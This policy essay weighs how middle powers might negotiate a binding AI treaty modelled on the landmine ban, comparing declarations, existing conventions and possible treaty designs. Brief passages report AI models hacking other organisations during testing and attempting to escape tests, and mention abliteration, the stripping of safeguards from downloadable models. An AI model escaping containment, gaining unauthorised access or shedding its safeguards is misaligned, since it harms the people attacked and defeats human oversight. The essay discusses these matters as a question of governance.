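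Six of the 11 governments that Lawson listed in the landmine core group backed the statement: Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and South Africa. Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates joined them, so the backers already include countries outside the wealthy West. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Britain, France, the United States and China were missing, and that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the statement does not ask for a slowdown.

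The two leaders have kept the group going. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that they held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries on 28 October. Experts from interested states will now discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

The September signatories are the nearest thing to a core group for AI. Like their agreement, the Ottawa Declaration set no date, but the states that endorsed it wanted a legally binding ban. The September signatories have agreed only to explore creating an institution, which they want to build through the UN. A majority could outvote the United States and China in the General Assembly, as one did over nuclear weapons, but the new institution could verify little without access to American and Chinese companies.

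Finland, Estonia and Latvia all backed the September statement, and all three have left the Mine Ban Treaty since December 2025. They evidently take AI seriously as a threat to their security, but the same concern for security would make them reluctant to accept limits that Russia did not.

### France and Britain

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and obtained a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A copy published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These three probably signed late, since the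 list was still growing according to Canada's page. The Dutch copy and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were among the companies that signed. Developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

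These commitments are voluntary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

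France can host such meetings, but its government has doubts about restricting frontier development. In September its finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the calls for a slowdown came from leading companies that wanted everyone behind them to slow down. The Paris Call fits that view because it asks developers to be careful but not to stop anything.

Britain has the strongest technical institution of any possible convener, the AI Security Institute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered its expertise in Paris and plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, Libnanews reports. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer work on testing and international AI rules, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The institute could give a treaty technical credibility, as the ICRC's military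 experts did for the mine ban, although a government body would look less neutral. If Chatham House is right that serious coordination will come only after a cross-border crisis, a country with experienced evaluators would be particularly useful then. But the G20 includes both superpowers and works by consensus, so Burnham's plan would not lead to a breakaway treaty.

### The missing draft and the money

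Private groups have written complete draft treaties, but no government seems to have adopted one and circulated it, as Austria did with its own draft of the mine ban treaty in November 1996. ControlAI and its allies are the most obvious campaign partners, though they want far more than any of these governments has offered.

Most of the public money goes to building AI. Canada and Germany are paying for Bengio's research on safer systems. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the two countries' alliance was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) published a proposal by Bengio and several research institutes for states to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. Such projects might make middle powers less dependent, but they would not restrain anyone.

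The Mine Ban Treaty's promise of clearance money gave poor countries a practical reason to join. An AI treaty could fund testing laboratories and trained staff in countries that lack them. The September signatories said countries in every region should have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, but did not say who would pay.

Norway seems the most plausible convener. Its prime minister, Støre, has launched a breakaway process before, and the country signed both declarations and has no frontier AI developer to protect. But Støre would have to decide that exploring an institution through the UN was taking too long, and he has given no sign of doing so.

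### The binding treaty that already exists

Middle powers have already led negotiations on one binding AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes neither the United States nor China, began work in 2019 on a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Canada took part in the negotiations, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September 2024 (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada mulls signing up to first global treaty on AI*).

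Members must make rules for how public bodies and companies in their territory develop and use AI. The systems must be reliable, respect privacy and not discriminate. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine or looking at something a machine generated. Members must also consider whether some uses are harmful enough to ban.

The AI convention took about five years to negotiate and exempts AI that governments use for national security. Accepting that exemption secured the American signature but made the treaty much weaker. The mine ban negotiators in Oslo refused an exception of that kind, and the United States did not sign. Hemmadi reports that many signatories of the AI convention had already passed or proposed stricter laws at home. The exemption matters more now than it did in 2024, because governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security question and could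 use the exemption to shield their most sensitive projects.

The convention could still be a useful starting point. Its members have agreed to consider banning particular uses, so they could negotiate a list of bans and add it as a protocol. That would probably take longer than a separate conference, but they would not need to create a new organisation.

### A ban on superintelligence

Landmines met four conditions that help show which AI subject would suit a breakaway treaty. Negotiators must be able to define the subject, and the conduct of the countries that join must be part of the problem. Enough voters must care about it to push their governments. The treaty must also do some good without the United States and China as members.

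A ban on superintelligence would address the largest danger, but members could not enforce it without compute limits, and middle powers have hardly any training runs to stop. Just Security argues that only a treaty or global institutions can ultimately control such systems, but that middle powers cannot regulate laboratories outside their territory. In July, more than 1,300 people, including leading scientists at the big AI companies, appealed to the American government for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research.

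The ban has some support among legislators in Canada and Britain. It would also keep members out of the AI race if they later pooled their computing power, but otherwise the result would be much like the nuclear ban.

Middle powers could instead write safety standards for dangerous experiments. Just Security compares frontier research to work on deadly germs. No treaty specifies how laboratories must contain those germs, but the World Health Organization (WHO) sets standards that many countries have put into law, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. An AI version might specify how developers must isolate a model that could try to escape. It would apply immediately to any laboratory in a member country. American companies could also adopt it, but the coalition could not compel them to. The WHO's standards, by comparison, spread because most countries accepted them.

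### A short list of forbidden uses

A treaty banning specific uses of AI would be the easiest to write and the most like the mine ban. Members might ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or chatbots sold to children without independent testing. A prosecutor can identify the person who made the image or sold the chatbot without measuring how capable the model was. Members' own conduct matters because the offenders, the victims and many of the sellers live in their countries.

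Governments are already responding to public concern about children. In November 2026 dozens of them, including Australia, Egypt, Germany, South Africa and Spain, signed a Children First Declaration that Macron promoted. The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026) quotes him as saying that no AI should reach children "without first being tested, evaluated and therefore authorised". Such a requirement is close to a treaty obligation, but the signatories promised tangible results only by 2045. A government that wanted faster action could reasonably demand a deadline as short as Axworthy's.

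Such a treaty would protect people even if no superpower joined, but each country could pass most of these bans by itself. A treaty would add more in cross-border cases, such as an app based in one member state that makes abusive images of a child in another. Members could promise to shut down the app, share evidence and extradite the operator.

Downloadable models would make the bans harder to enforce because users can strip out a model's safeguards, a practice called abliteration, and run it at home. The companies that signed the Paris Call acknowledged this risk but promised no specific remedy. As with improvised mines, members would have to find and prosecute the people responsible.

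The main weakness is that a government worried about losing control of AI could sign the treaty and use it as an excuse to postpone limits on training.

### Conditions for selling and hosting models

Members could also agree on common conditions for selling frontier models in their countries or running them in local data centres. Regulators can detect a sale or a data centre much more easily than they can measure a model's capabilities. Negotiators would need a compute threshold to decide which models the conditions covered, but they could lower it over time. A company whose model was wrongly included would have to do some extra testing but could continue its research.

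A treaty could take its conditions from the Paris Call, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral promised disclosure, outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and protection for internal researchers. It could require companies to meet them to get a licence to sell or host. This would answer much of the criticism that the declaration cannot be enforced, and it would apply the same rules to Google and Meta. The signatories would find it awkward to call the conditions unreasonable, although they might object to the regulator deciding when outside testing was "appropriate".

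How members act matters because they compete for investment in data centres. If Canada required tests and Norway did not, a developer could build in Norway to avoid them. Common rules would remove that advantage within the coalition, but a developer could still gain one by building outside it, in Texas for example.

Voters care about data centres, but mostly for local reasons. Global News reports that, after opposition in Canada and the United States, Solomon announced a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies to limit noise and pollution and to work with communities on water and electricity. Campaigners might persuade those communities to ask for safety conditions as well. But a company could also offer them cheaper electricity and a quieter building if they asked fewer questions about its models.

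American control over access is a more serious problem. In June 2026, Washington cut off foreign users less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended its most advanced model to institutions in 15 partner countries, as Winter-Levy and colleagues recount. They expect tighter restrictions if AI advances quickly. Rules on sales would then cover only the weaker models that the United States allowed abroad. Hosting rules would still cover any training inside the coalition, but companies would have a reason to train less there.

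Even if the superpowers did not join, these rules would give member states their first legal power over frontier developers, but the most dangerous models might never reach those states.

### A shared body for incidents and testing

An organisation that collects incident reports and tests models would be the easiest of the four to start, because governments already do part of the work. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Australia and Canada have agreed to exchange methods and do joint research through their safety institutes. Both countries were founding members of an international network of such institutes. The Paris signatories said they would consider whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

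Members would have to define an incident. A successful attack on a hospital counts, but companies might argue about a model's failed attempt to escape a test. The Paris Call refers to "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and to earlier warning signs, without defining either. Members could start with events that everyone recognises as incidents, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and extend the list as they learned more.

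Outsiders could report many of these events even if the developer did not. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked other organisations during testing. If a treaty required organisations to report such attacks, victims in member states could tell the shared body about some cases directly. It would know much less about experiments that stayed inside a company in the United States or China.

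Testing depends more on the developers' consent. Just Security describes a June 2026 US order that gives Washington early access to the most advanced models. The arrangement is officially voluntary and mainly concerns cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Middle powers have no similar order, so their evaluators might see a model only after American officials finish with it, or not at all. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, so some members might resist a common test.

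Few voters will campaign for a reporting database, but it may not need them, because companies and governments have already endorsed the idea and nobody would have to give up a product. However, a body with little public support could easily be denied money or information, which is a good reason to put the duty to report in a treaty. Governments would also find it easier to share sensitive findings if the treaty protected those findings from disclosure.

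The body would be more useful if paired with rules on selling and hosting. If every country invented its own test, developers would face conflicting demands and look for the easiest regulator. Members could set up the body first, then make its tests a condition of sale once the tests worked.

A convener could copy Belgium's 1997 method to find out which governments are serious. It would circulate a short declaration committing governments to sign both sets of rules by a fixed date, and give a vote only to those that endorsed it. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are the obvious ones to ask first because they signed both of the autumn's statements on frontier AI.
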